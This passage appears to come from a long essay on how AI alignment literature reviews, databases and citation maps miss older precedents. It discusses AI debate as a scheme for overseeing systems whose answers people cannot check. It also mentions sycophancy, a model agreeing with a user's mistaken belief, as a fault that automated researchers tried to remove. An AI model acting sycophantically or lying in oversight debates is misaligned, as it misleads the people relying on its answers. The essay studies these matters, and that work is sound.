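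The review still contained some errors. A reader from the company AE Studio reported that the entry on its work listed three outputs under titles that didn't exist, although the links led to real work. The only critique in the entry was invented, and its web address contained the word "example". The reader suspected that a language model was responsible, but Arb Research had said that people wrote the whole review and used models only for simple tasks under close supervision. An invented reference is worse than a missing one for someone checking whether an idea is new, because they waste time looking for it.

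The compilers relied on readers for corrections from the start. Leech warned that the 2023 edition probably contained more than ten false claims and said that "shouting at us is encouraged". When the neuroscience-minded researcher Steven Byrnes noticed that the 2024 edition had dropped his agenda, he said so in a comment and a compiler restored it. This method works well for people who read the forums, but not for outsiders, such as an economist who has never heard of the survey and so can't report being left out.

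### Changes to the categories

In 2023 Leech sorted agendas mainly into understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the alignment problem, and theory. By 2025 the main division was between "black-box" work on a model's behaviour and "white-box" work on its internals. Theory kept its own section, and tests of AI systems had become numerous enough to get one too. Arb Research also added sections on AI companies, training data and systems with many agents. The compilers said they now grouped work less by charismatic leaders and more by type of solution, which should make it easier to see when two groups have the same idea.

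They added three fields in 2024 and kept them in 2025. The fields give the kind of work, such as engineering or mathematics, how hard the researchers seem to expect alignment to be, and which problems the agenda might solve, from a list that David Dalrymple (davidad) published in 2023. *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under the tendency of a capable agent to resist correction.

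In 2024 the compilers hoped to show funders how much money each agenda had already received, but this proved hard. In 2025 they named funders but did not collect public funding figures. They kept the staff estimates, usually given as wide ranges such as 1 to 10.

Those estimates depend heavily on what counts as alignment work. In 2026 a forum post titled *PSA* claimed that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions it named were the Alignment Research Center, one newly announced group, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter who also counted work on today's models put the total at a few hundred. A funder could therefore conclude from the same facts that the field is crowded or that it is nearly empty.

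### Where two entries lead

Natural abstractions is an agenda in the theory section of the 2025 edition. Wentworth, its best-known researcher, suspects that many different minds would divide the world into similar concepts. For example, people and an AI might both learn the concept of a tree, because it is a useful summary of a great many molecules. If so, researchers might find human concepts inside an AI and use them to check or redirect its goals. The entry estimates that one to ten people work on this.

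An estimated 30 to 60 people work on data attribution, an empirical agenda. They try to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples so that, for example, if a model gives dangerous advice, someone can identify the documents that led to it.

The table below sorts the outputs listed for each agenda by title and lead author. A researcher counts as named if the entry lists them under "some names".

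| Kind of output | Natural abstractions | Data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 3 | 0 |
| Papers led by a named researcher | 3 | 6 |
| Other papers | 3 | 6 |
| Talks | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **12** |
| Published before the agenda began | 0 | 0 |

Neither list contains work that predates the agenda, mostly because of the one-year window, and the exceptions to that window are only slightly older. The lists differ more in their use of forum posts. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page shows that one of the three posts under natural abstractions is by Thane Ruthenis. The others are by Abram Demski and a user called Q Home.

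The "other papers" are more useful for finding older work than the total suggests. For example, the project's *Natural abstractions* page includes *Getting aligned on representational alignment* and names all 33 of its authors. They come from psychology and neuroscience as well as machine learning, and they wrote the paper partly to give those fields a common language for comparing how minds and machines represent things. One of them, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, introduced a method in 2008 for comparing brains and computer models. A reader could therefore go directly from Wentworth's agenda to neuroscience by opening this paper.

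The "see also" links reach less far beyond the survey. The entry on natural abstractions has six: causal abstractions, representational alignment, convergent abstractions, feature universality, the Platonic representation hypothesis and microscope AI. Causal abstractions is another entry in the same survey. Representational alignment and the Platonic representation hypothesis lead to academic research, but none of the six is an older field. The entry on data attribution has one link, to the survey's own entry on data quality.

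The best route to older work is one of the four critiques listed for natural abstractions, *Natural Abstractions* (2023) by Erik, Leon and Lawrence. They summarised Wentworth's claims and formally proved several of his theorems. They call one of these the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois (gKPD) theorem, after three mathematicians who published the original result in the 1930s.

That result concerns sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything in the data relevant to some unknown quantity. For example, someone estimating a coin's bias from a hundred tosses needs only the number of heads, not the whole sequence. Koopman, Pitman and Darmois showed that, under certain conditions, only some families of probability distributions allow a summary that stays small however much data arrives. Wentworth's abstractions are also summaries that keep what is relevant and discard the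 rest, so statisticians had been working on a closely related question for about eighty years. Wentworth acknowledges this in his name for the theorem, but a reader of the survey would have to open a critique and look up an abbreviation to learn of the connection.

Readers interested in data attribution can find older work much more easily, although the compilers gave them no more help. Three of the twelve titles contain the phrase "influence functions". An influence function measures how much an estimate would change if one data point counted for slightly more. A billionaire has a large influence on a town's average income and almost none on its median. The statistician Frank Hampel developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, and machine-learning researchers kept the name when they applied the idea to neural networks. Anyone who searches for the phrase will therefore find the older literature.

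Agent foundations has its own entry, which lists ten outputs. Its three "see also" links lead to two other entries and to Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations. One of the outputs is *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth and colleagues. Like Larks, Arb Research doesn't mention that the phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory, but a reader could find Kalai and Lehrer's work by searching for it.

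### Whether newcomers and funders need precedents

Arb Research wanted to help people look up current work, show new researchers their options, and tell readers whom to ask for better information. The compilers could fairly say that they never promised to find precedents. They also admitted that they lacked specialist knowledge of almost all the agendas. Spending two hours on each of 70 agendas takes about 140 hours, and a specialist could need a good part of that time to trace the history of just one.

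This is a good defence of the time they spent, but it doesn't address what newcomers need. Experienced researchers may already know that natural abstractions are related to sufficient statistics. Newcomers probably don't, and they are the readers most likely to choose a project from the list and spend a year on it. Funders have a similar problem, since they can learn from an entry that nobody else is paying for a piece of work, but not that someone finished it decades ago.

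Leech also wanted to support something close to a search for precedents. He wanted to help readers who had just seen a "surprising new insight" find out who else was working on it, and he had complained that nobody knew which ideas others had renamed.

Adding a field for precedents would take little work if the compilers were willing to leave it blank for some entries. They could ask the 50 researchers who already check entries what people used to call the idea and which other disciplines study it. Many wouldn't know, but a question mark, like the ones Leech used for Yudkowsky's criteria, would at least show newcomers that nobody had looked.

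One commenter on the first edition proposed a community wiki in which researchers would describe their own agendas. This would make the entries more accurate, but researchers can't add precedents they don't know about. Another suggestion was an openly opinionated survey that would cover the whole field from one perspective and state which assumptions each agenda depends on. That would probably reveal more precedents, because a statistician can recognise a plainly stated assumption without knowing the agenda's name.

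### The community's own names

Terminology affects which papers the compilers find. For example, a search for "AI safety" would miss most economists' papers on incomplete contracts. The word "alignment" also has unrelated meanings, so Arb Research had to remove papers on sequence indexing from its search results.

In 2024 the compilers replaced "prosaic alignment", the usual forum term for improving current models through feedback, with "iterative alignment", because they thought a category should have a name that the people in it would accept. This was considerate, but the new name is also an alignment term. Most of the engineers doing this work call it post-training, and Arb Research itself says they don't think of their work as an agenda.

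Causal abstraction means describing a complicated system with a simpler model of causes and effects, as when someone explains a thermostat without mentioning electrons. The 2023 entry introduced the idea with "Wentworth 2020", but Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who study causation in computer science and philosophy, had published *Abstracting Causal Models* in 2019. Although the entry also listed an academic paper, a reader might have concluded from the attribution that the idea began on a forum. In the 2024 edition, the compilers dropped the reference to Wentworth and named Atticus Geiger, an academic researcher whose papers lead back to the earlier work on causation.

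Many of the other categories have names that academics would recognise, such as debate, unlearning and data attribution. In the entry on theory for aligning multiple AIs, the compilers mention evolutionary and computational game theory, which gives a newcomer two good search terms. The unfamiliar names are mostly in the theory section. An outsider would be unlikely to search for "tiling agents" or "high-actuation spaces", for example. Tiling agents can build successors or modify themselves without losing their goals. An economist might see a resemblance to research on how people can bind their future selves, but only after reading the description.

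Better names alone wouldn't add older papers to the survey, because the compilers would still exclude almost everything more than a year old. But better names would change what readers search for next. A reader who looks up "natural abstractions" will mostly find Wentworth and his critics. If they also know the terms "sufficient statistics" and "natural kinds", they can find a century of statistics and a long debate in philosophy about whether the world comes already divided into categories.

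## Databases and maps of the alignment literature

The reviews and surveys so far depended heavily on what a few people had read and which names they recognised. Between 2020 and 2022, two teams tried to reduce that dependence. One collected work that met a written rule, and the other gathered thousands of documents and used software to sort them.

### Riedel and Deibel's database

In 2020 Jess Riedel, who later helped launch the alignment journal, and Angelica Deibel released a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess organisations and to give later projects something to build on. The database included about 360 papers, books and reports that 17 safety organisations had produced since 2016, and Riedel and Deibel tried to make this part nearly complete.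 It also included about 570 other items, such as blog posts, older work and research from elsewhere, but its coverage of these had many gaps.

Riedel and Deibel included a work only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, and left out work that its authors would probably have written anyway. Larks had used a similar test to decide what a donation achieved. In a bibliography, this test excludes almost every precedent, including the hypothetical 1974 theorem about inspecting machines. But it kept the project manageable, since far more papers are relevant to safety than two people could classify as a side project.

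The pair classified more than 1,500 papers, many of them from the reference lists of earlier reviews, and kept those that failed the test under the tag "NotSafety". Someone looking for precedents might do better searching these than the main database, because they include work that AI safety reviewers had cited but that was written for other reasons.

Jacob Steinhardt, whose overview Larks recommended, objected in the comments that collecting papers by organisation had left out important work. He compared two 2019 papers whose first author was Dan Hendrycks. AugMix introduced a method of training image classifiers on mixtures of distorted pictures, and Common Corruptions introduced a test of whether classifiers still recognise blurred or noisy pictures. Common Corruptions had four times as many citations and would have topped the database's 2019 list by a wide margin, but only AugMix was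 in the database. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations. He thought this bias probably hurt junior PhD students most.

Riedel replied that the database favoured safety organisations rather than large ones, and that small organisations were more likely to answer emails asking for their papers. Riedel added the missing work but expected to drop it at the next review, along with much of DeepMind's similar research, because people would have done such work even without concern about transformative AI.

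Steinhardt then gave a harder example, verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave as required for a whole range of inputs. If a few MIRI researchers had worked on it and academics had ignored them, he said, the database would have included their papers. In fact, two early academic papers had shown promising ways to do it and many people had built on them, but the database had left one of them out. Riedel agreed that the hypothetical MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either, and admitted that a layman couldn't tell from the abstracts that the real papers were notable. Following citations might have shown this, but the pair had tried it and found too few new papers per hour of work.

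Even with a written rule, somebody had to guess why each paper existed, and the authors' employer was the easiest clue.

### How Kirchner and colleagues made their map

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected much more.

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Alignment papers on the preprint server arXiv | 707 |
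| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Summaries from Shah's newsletter | 420 |
| Reports and papers published elsewhere | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

For comparison, they also collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts, 1,000 papers on quantum physics and 1,679 papers that the alignment papers cited.

Their list of alignment papers began with Riedel and Deibel's database. They added papers from Larks's 2021 review, a reading list by the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Shah's newsletter, as well as some they found themselves.

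They made the map from the forum posts and arXiv papers in four steps:

1. They took each document's title and abstract. If a post had no abstract, they used its first few paragraphs.
2. A language model called SPECTER turned each text into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates. Texts on similar subjects get similar coordinates.
3. A standard method called k-means sorted the texts into five groups. It picks five centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats until the groups settle.
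4. Another program squeezed the 768 coordinates into two, so that the team could print the result as a map.

The team chose five groups because adding more improved the fit only slightly, though they acknowledged the choice was partly subjective. To name the groups, they looked at who had written the most in each and skimmed the articles.

| Cluster | Articles | Most prolific author | Where most of it appeared |
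|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | Alignment Forum |

(The clusters add up to 3,201 articles, more than the 2,845 posts and papers in the first table. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

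"Tool alignment" covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, and "agent alignment" covers systems that act in an environment, such as robots. "Alignment foundations" is roughly agent foundations. Its five most prolific authors have 444 articles between them, up to 45 per cent of the cluster, depending on how many they wrote together. The equivalent figure for tool alignment is at most 13 per cent. If those five had all missed the same book on game theory, few others in the cluster could have noticed.

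### What a gap on the map means

In Kirchner and colleagues' data, the number of alignment papers on arXiv at first seemed to fall sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept rising. They suspected that the drop came from relying on reading lists from 2020 or earlier. Riedel and Deibel had found a similar drop in technical papers from the safety organisations they covered, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. They couldn't explain it, but suggested the pandemic and missing papers among the possible causes.

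To check, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers, using the 707 papers they had collected as positive examples and the 1,679 papers that those papers cited as negative examples. They trained it on 80 per cent of the examples and tested it on the rest. Given one paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. The drop disappeared when they ran the classifier on everything in arXiv's main AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75 per cent.

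This was a sensible way to update an old reading list, but it makes precedents harder to find. The team trained the classifier to reject papers like its 1,679 negative examples, which were papers from outside the field that alignment researchers had cited. A known precedent would be among those papers.

The map also shows a gap between alignment foundations and the more applied clusters, which is easy to misread. In a forum post about the project, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* (2022), the team described alignment foundations as "largely disconnected" from those clusters, based on its position on the map. A map made from text shows only that the clusters are written differently, though the team's claim may well be true. The team acknowledged that differences in format between posts and papers affect the coordinates. When they added the 4,621 papers, some of the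 space between alignment foundations and agent alignment filled in, so part of that gap had also come from missing papers.

Text similarity can also miss a match. Two papers that prove the same theorem may end up far apart if one uses the term "inspection intervals" and the other "watchman agents". SPECTER is partly protected against this because its developers trained it to place papers near the ones they cite. It can therefore learn that two vocabularies are related if academics often cite across them, but not that a forum term matches an older term if no academic has linked the two.

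*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers nine years of a major machine-learning conference, suggests that papers often look alike because they target the same benchmark and follow the same predecessor. The closeness of two papers therefore does not prove reinvention.

All of this requires both documents to be in the collection. The 1974 paper does not appear on the map because nobody in alignment had listed it.

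### Who cites whom, and who works with whom

Citations are better evidence that one researcher has used another's work. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) shows how to measure this, using 573,126 citations in research on language processing, machine learning and computer vision. The method compares how often papers cite their own field with how often they would if authors chose citations at random. For example, if a third of all papers were about vision and vision researchers gave 80 per cent of their citations to vision papers, the ratio would be 2.4. The actual ratios for the three fields were between 2.1 and 2.7.

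*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also traces citations to and from outside fields. Machine learning, for instance, cites statistics and probability heavily but is cited much less in return. Neither of these papers treats alignment separately. A similar count for alignment would show how much its researchers draw on economics or the philosophy of probability.

The recent studies that do cover AI safety mostly compare it with AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody can be held responsible for. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. In the resulting network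 of 4,564 authors, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one of the two communities.

That figure is less decisive than it seems. Roytburg and Miller also report separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, and the three are consistent only if the calculation ignores authors who had worked on both subjects. Those authors make up 51 per cent of the network.

They also argue that contact between the communities depends on a handful of people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from having a few very well-connected authors, whatever their subject. Their better evidence is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps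 of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random.

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy measure of influence. That is reasonable for a study of collaboration, but people can read and use a paper without meeting its author. The study also leaves out preprints and everything before 2020, so it can't measure links to older fields. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes the study as an investigation of "citation patterns", which could lead a reader to think, wrongly, that someone had already counted the citations.

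In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) came closer to measuring use. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, and used a language model to analyse the full text of nearly all of them. Seventy-five per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. The model also scored how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and combined the two fields' ideas, and 95.4 per cent of the papers scored as "disengaged".

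Disengagement isn't always a fault, since a paper about noisy training data has no particular reason to discuss ethics. The scores are uncertain too. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher figures aren't based on independent judgements.

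They mention reinvention as a risk, writing that one community may "rediscover" another's concepts without citing them if the two share conferences but talk past each other. They don't count any cases, and they say their data may miss what happens on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They built the safety half of their data from a systematic review of peer-reviewed papers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), and from the output of 35 laboratories and individuals named in earlier surveys. One of those was the 2024 Shallow Review, a forum survey, so what this academic study counted as AI safety depended partly on it.

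*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences to see whether safety research deals with racial harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. The study also shows how fast the field has grown, although it doesn't trace citations. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to about 1,300 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Few reviewers could read 1,300 papers a year, let alone search for precedents for each one.

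People who reinvent a theorem don't cite the original, so even a complete record of citations wouldn't show reinvention directly. The pattern to look for is two groups of papers with similar content and no citations between them, like the separate literatures that Swanson and Smalheiser looked for in medicine. None of these studies of AI safety looked for that pattern between alignment and an older field. Forum posts would make it harder to find because, according to *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, academics had no easy way to cite a post, so some who used one may not have cited it.

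### Searching with language models

Language models can now do much of the reading that Riedel and Deibel had no time for. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* introduces a database that its developer built with Anthropic's model and planned to extend with forum posts, using a later version of the dataset from Kirchner and colleagues. *The Guardrail* announces a website that uses a Google model to filter and tag new arXiv papers every day. It also ranks ten papers each week by significance and novelty. Both projects help people keep up with recent work, so, like Shah's spreadsheet, they leave out older literature. A model may recognise an old idea from its training, but only if someone asks it to look for earlier versions.

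Jan Kirchner, first author of the 2022 map, later helped test whether a literature review makes AI systems better at alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train small language models to remove faults such as sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Four "librarian" agents first surveyed earlier methods. Five research agents then proposed and tested their own methods, and shared the results on an internal forum so that they could extend one another's code instead of reinventing it. Before each test, an agent had to write a short paper with at least five references.

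The agents closed 29.4 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on sycophancy when they had the librarians' survey, and 20.7 per cent when they didn't. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once and call the result suggestive. In a separate test of the internal forum, the complete system scored only 23.3 per cent. If the two complete runs were otherwise alike, chance can move the score by six points, which is most of the survey's apparent benefit.

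The agents also stayed close to the best-known work. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a single 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues added an AI judge that accepted only sufficiently novel methods, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100. The new winner did at least as well on the main tests but worse on a separate audit of longer conversations.

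These agents were looking for recent machine-learning methods, which mostly use the same terms as the problem the agents had to solve. Finding a precedent in another field is harder. One test would be to give a model a post on agent foundations, with any mention of the older field removed, and see whether it can name the economist or statistician who had the idea first. The post would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might repeat a comment that had already pointed out the precedent.

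## Reviews that start from an academic discipline

Specialists in an older field can recognise its ideas in alignment research without help from a language model. The reviewers described so far mostly started with alignment research and then looked at other fields, if at all. A reviewer can instead start with an established discipline and ask which alignment problems it already addresses. Such a reviewer knows the discipline's names for its ideas, which removes one of the main obstacles to finding a precedent. But they will probably notice only precedents from their own discipline, and may overestimate how much it covers.

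*Alignment Gaps*, the Ericsson employee's forum post from 2024, is the clearest example. The author based its four alignment topics loosely on an introductory course. They called the matches with academic research an "informed guess" and warned that they knew more about formal methods, especially argumentation, than about machine learning. (Formal methods are ways of describing a system in logic and proving things about it.)

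The commenter who brought up mice enjoyed the post and hadn't known about the research on argumentation. They agreed that psychologists who study people should know that research on mice exists, but didn't think every paper needed a paragraph about it. The author said researchers could mention related work, reject it with reasons or use it, and dismissed citing for its own sake as "only the metrics game". Who is right depends on how close the two fields are, which varies a lot among the four pairings.

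### Interpretability and formal verification

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the internal components of a trained neural network to find out how they produce its behaviour. The author pairs this with formal verification, in which researchers translate a network into logical formulas and prove, for example, that a collision-avoidance system never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left.

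The same methods can produce explanations that are guaranteed to hold. For a bank's lending model, a program might find a minimal set of conditions, such as an income above £40,000 and no missed payments, that ensures approval whatever the other inputs are. The author suggests that interpretability researchers could also translate "circuits", groups of components that perform a task together, into a formal language and study the logical relationships among them.

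Critics usually object that these tools can't handle large networks. The author accepts this in part, but says that modern tools can check some properties of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters in seconds, citing only a personal communication for the speed. The author also calls it "absurd" that researchers won't spend a fraction of their computing budget on verification.

Size is one obstacle. Another is that nobody can write down the set of all requests for dangerous advice, or the set of all honest answers, so for a language model there is often nothing precise to put into the formula.

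The commenter is mostly right about this pairing. Verification can establish that a network has some property, while interpretability researchers want to know how the network works. A proof that the collision-avoidance system never turns left wouldn't identify the components responsible. Interpretability researchers who ignore verification may miss useful tools, but they are unlikely to prove its theorems again. The author asked for little more than a sentence or two on the relationship, which would be enough.

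### Debate and dialogue games

The pairing on debate is the strongest, and it is also in the author's own specialty. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to supervise AI systems whose answers are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Their game has five steps:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
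3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport and never heard of the express service, but can follow each step. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, making honesty the best strategy.

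Argumentation researchers had long studied games of this sort. Prakken's *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006) traced the subject to medieval times, and its modern form to Charles Hamblin's work in 1970 and 1971. In Prakken's main example, Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he says it has an airbag. She concedes the airbag but claims the car isn't safe, because newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then gives a different reason, the car's high top speed, and Paul takes back his claim.

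A formal dialogue game specifies which of these moves each player may make, when, and with what effect. After Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag, he is committed under the rules to the claim that it has one. Olga may concede this claim or ask why he believes it, and in some games she may also offer a counterargument. The table compares the main rules with those of the 2018 proposal.

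| Rule | Prakken's account of persuasion games | Irving and colleagues' debate |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Claim, ask why, give reasons, concede, retract, question | Any short statement |
| Protocol | Sets out which moves are legal at each point | The agents take turns |
| Commitments | Claims and concessions add to a player's commitments, and retractions remove them | Each agent states an answer at the start |
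| End | No legal move remains | The agents reach a limit, or one resigns |
| Winner | In the simplest two-player version, Paul wins if Olga concedes his claim, and Olga wins if he retracts it | The judge decides who said the most useful true thing |

The older research would have been particularly useful on commitments. Irving and colleagues tested debate with two programs arguing about which handwritten digit was in an image. The judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. When shown six random pixels instead, it identified 59.4 per cent of digits. In a debate with six pixels, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, but only 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its story. With four pixels the gap was larger, 85.2 against 59.7 per cent.

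So a single rule about commitment accounted for much of the difference. The three researchers worked it out themselves, but Prakken had already described a range of such rules. In some games a player must keep all their commitments consistent, while in others they must do so only when the opponent demands it. In one system from 1979, a player who doesn't challenge a claim becomes committed to it.

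The two kinds of game also differ on whether a player may switch arguments. Olga won after switching from newspaper reports to the car's top speed. She would have lost under the 2018 rules, because an agent that switches arguments admits defeat. Irving and colleagues wanted this rule so that a short debate would follow a single path through an enormous number of possible arguments. Prakken had already named protocols that allow only one reply to each move "unique-reply" and those that allow several "multiple-reply".

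Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, added a neutral judge to persuasion games, most of which have nobody outside the argument to pick the winner. He did so because people in court try to persuade the judge, not each other. In his example, a plaintiff claims 500 euros under a contract. The defendant first denies having signed it and then pleads insanity. The judge decides who must prove what, refuses to admit a lab report that arrived too late, and rejects the claim because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register.

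One of the judge's tools is the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is balanced. AI debate needs something similar. Irving and colleagues wanted agents to be able to admit that a question was too hard, but saw that debate would be useless if an agent could always win by arguing that nobody can know. They also suggested studying when legal arguments reach the truth. They cited psychologists on how people judge arguments and a radio programme on competitive debating, but no research on formal argumentation, although the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* had published Prakken's model of legal argument ten years earlier.

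Their main theoretical result couldn't have come from that research, though. It concerns how much a judge with little computing power can decide. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about forty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. With perfect play, debates like this can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

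The closest precedent for this result is *Making Games Short*, a 1997 theoretical computer science paper by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian about two players with unlimited computing power who compete in front of a referee with very little. Irving and colleagues cited a textbook for the theorem they used, but not this paper. *Alignment Gaps*, written by a specialist in argumentation, identifies a precedent in that field but doesn't mention Feige and Kilian's paper either.

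Prakken's review also left open whether the truth wins, which is what alignment researchers most wanted to know. It covers the rules of the game but not how to play well, and he wrote that the theory of persuasion protocols "still largely awaits exploration". A player's public commitments may differ from their private beliefs, as when a guilty defendant pleads innocence. *Alignment Gaps* says that researchers have since studied strategies thoroughly, including those for reaching truthful conclusions. But no theory of which moves are allowed could establish whether human judges are good enough, which Irving and colleagues treated as a question for experiments.

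Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already done what the post's author asks for. They wrote that Prakken's formal language suited their purposes and proposed using rules like his for commitments. They explained that they had less use for the large literature that follows Phan Minh Dung's 1995 work on which arguments survive attack, because it concentrates on reasoning in which people can withdraw claims. It also takes the structure of the arguments as given, whereas they wanted to connect arguments to facts about the world. Their reference list includes three Alignment Forum posts, so academics could also find forum work through the paper.

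Kovařík and Carey's own contribution was to measure how far the winning answer in a debate is from the truth. They showed that, in their model, a debate always produces the truth if each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, but can produce a completely wrong answer if each side is one turn short. For example, suppose a claim is true only if eleven facts all hold. If each debater can reveal eleven facts, the honest one can always prove the claim. If each can reveal only ten, the honest debater can't finish the proof, and the liar can win by talking about something else.

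Later theorists built mainly on the connection with computational complexity. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for example, one agent follows a written plan for reviewing scientific studies. When the plan asks whether a study has a clear flaw, the agent estimates how likely a person is to say yes, and its opponent can stop the process if it believes the agent has made a mistake. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues designed a protocol for questions that break down into sufficiently stable smaller ones. They proved that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do better on such questions.

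The comparison with mice fails for debate because both literatures study two agents exchanging arguments in front of a judge, and either side might search for the words "debate" and "argument". *Alignment Gaps* is right that the 2018 paper should have mentioned dialogue games, which would have supplied better rules and terms for the exchange. But the omission probably did the field little harm, since Kovařík and Carey made the connection about eighteen months later and the most important theorems came from elsewhere.

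### Human values and social choice

*Alignment Gaps* pairs value alignment, or making an AI's preferences match people's, with computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. AI developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train a model to predict their choices. When they train one model on several people's choices, they are combining preferences, whether or not they think of it that way.

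Suppose three people rank three answers. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and another C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every answer loses to some other answer. A model that gives each answer a single score, and weighs these comparisons equally, will score all three the same, even though a majority prefers A to B. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and social choice theorists have since studied many ways of dealing with them.

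The commenter thought that citing early work on preferences was more nuanced. They saw learning people's values as closer to engineering than to science, so they thought the choice of citations depended on which earlier solutions readers would find useful to compare. They doubted that many papers needed a comparison with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. The author replied that even a quick look at the literature would show how extensively researchers had studied learning and reasoning about values.

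The commenter has the better case for a system that learns one person's preferences, because most of social choice theory is about disagreements between people. But developers who train a system on the choices of hundreds of people have to settle those disagreements somehow, so the author has the better case there.

The author also criticises *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, a preprint that uses some ideas from social choice but dismisses the field as inadequate. This complaint is weaker, because one of the options the author later offered the commenter was to explain why a field doesn't apply. The preprint met that standard for social choice if it gave good reasons.

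### Cooperation and fairness

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems and people can work together for everyone's benefit. The author praised a well-known preprint on the field's open problems for covering game theory, negotiation and research on systems with many agents. They had no complaint about missing references and only suggested that cooperation researchers might also benefit from work on algorithmic fairness.

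Fairness researchers ask, for example, whether a lender should treat similar applicants alike or approve similar shares of different groups. If 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another earn enough to repay a loan, a lender who looks only at income will approve twice as large a share of the first group. The author cites a well-known result that, under standard assumptions, nobody can guarantee both kinds of fairness at once.

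This is a real constraint, but it mostly concerns how one decision-maker treats many people, whereas cooperation researchers study several decision-makers who affect one another. Research on dividing goods fairly seems much closer, and the author had already listed it under social choice. The comparison with mice fits this pairing best. A paper on how two AI systems can negotiate a deal doesn't need a paragraph about lending.

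### Why agent foundations was left out

*Alignment Gaps* leaves out agent foundations as "too broad and too vague to cover". Its author thought anything in research on autonomous agents might be relevant, such as work on software agents that reason with beliefs, desires and intentions. The review omits three other topics, one because it was too recent and two because the author "just didn't bother".

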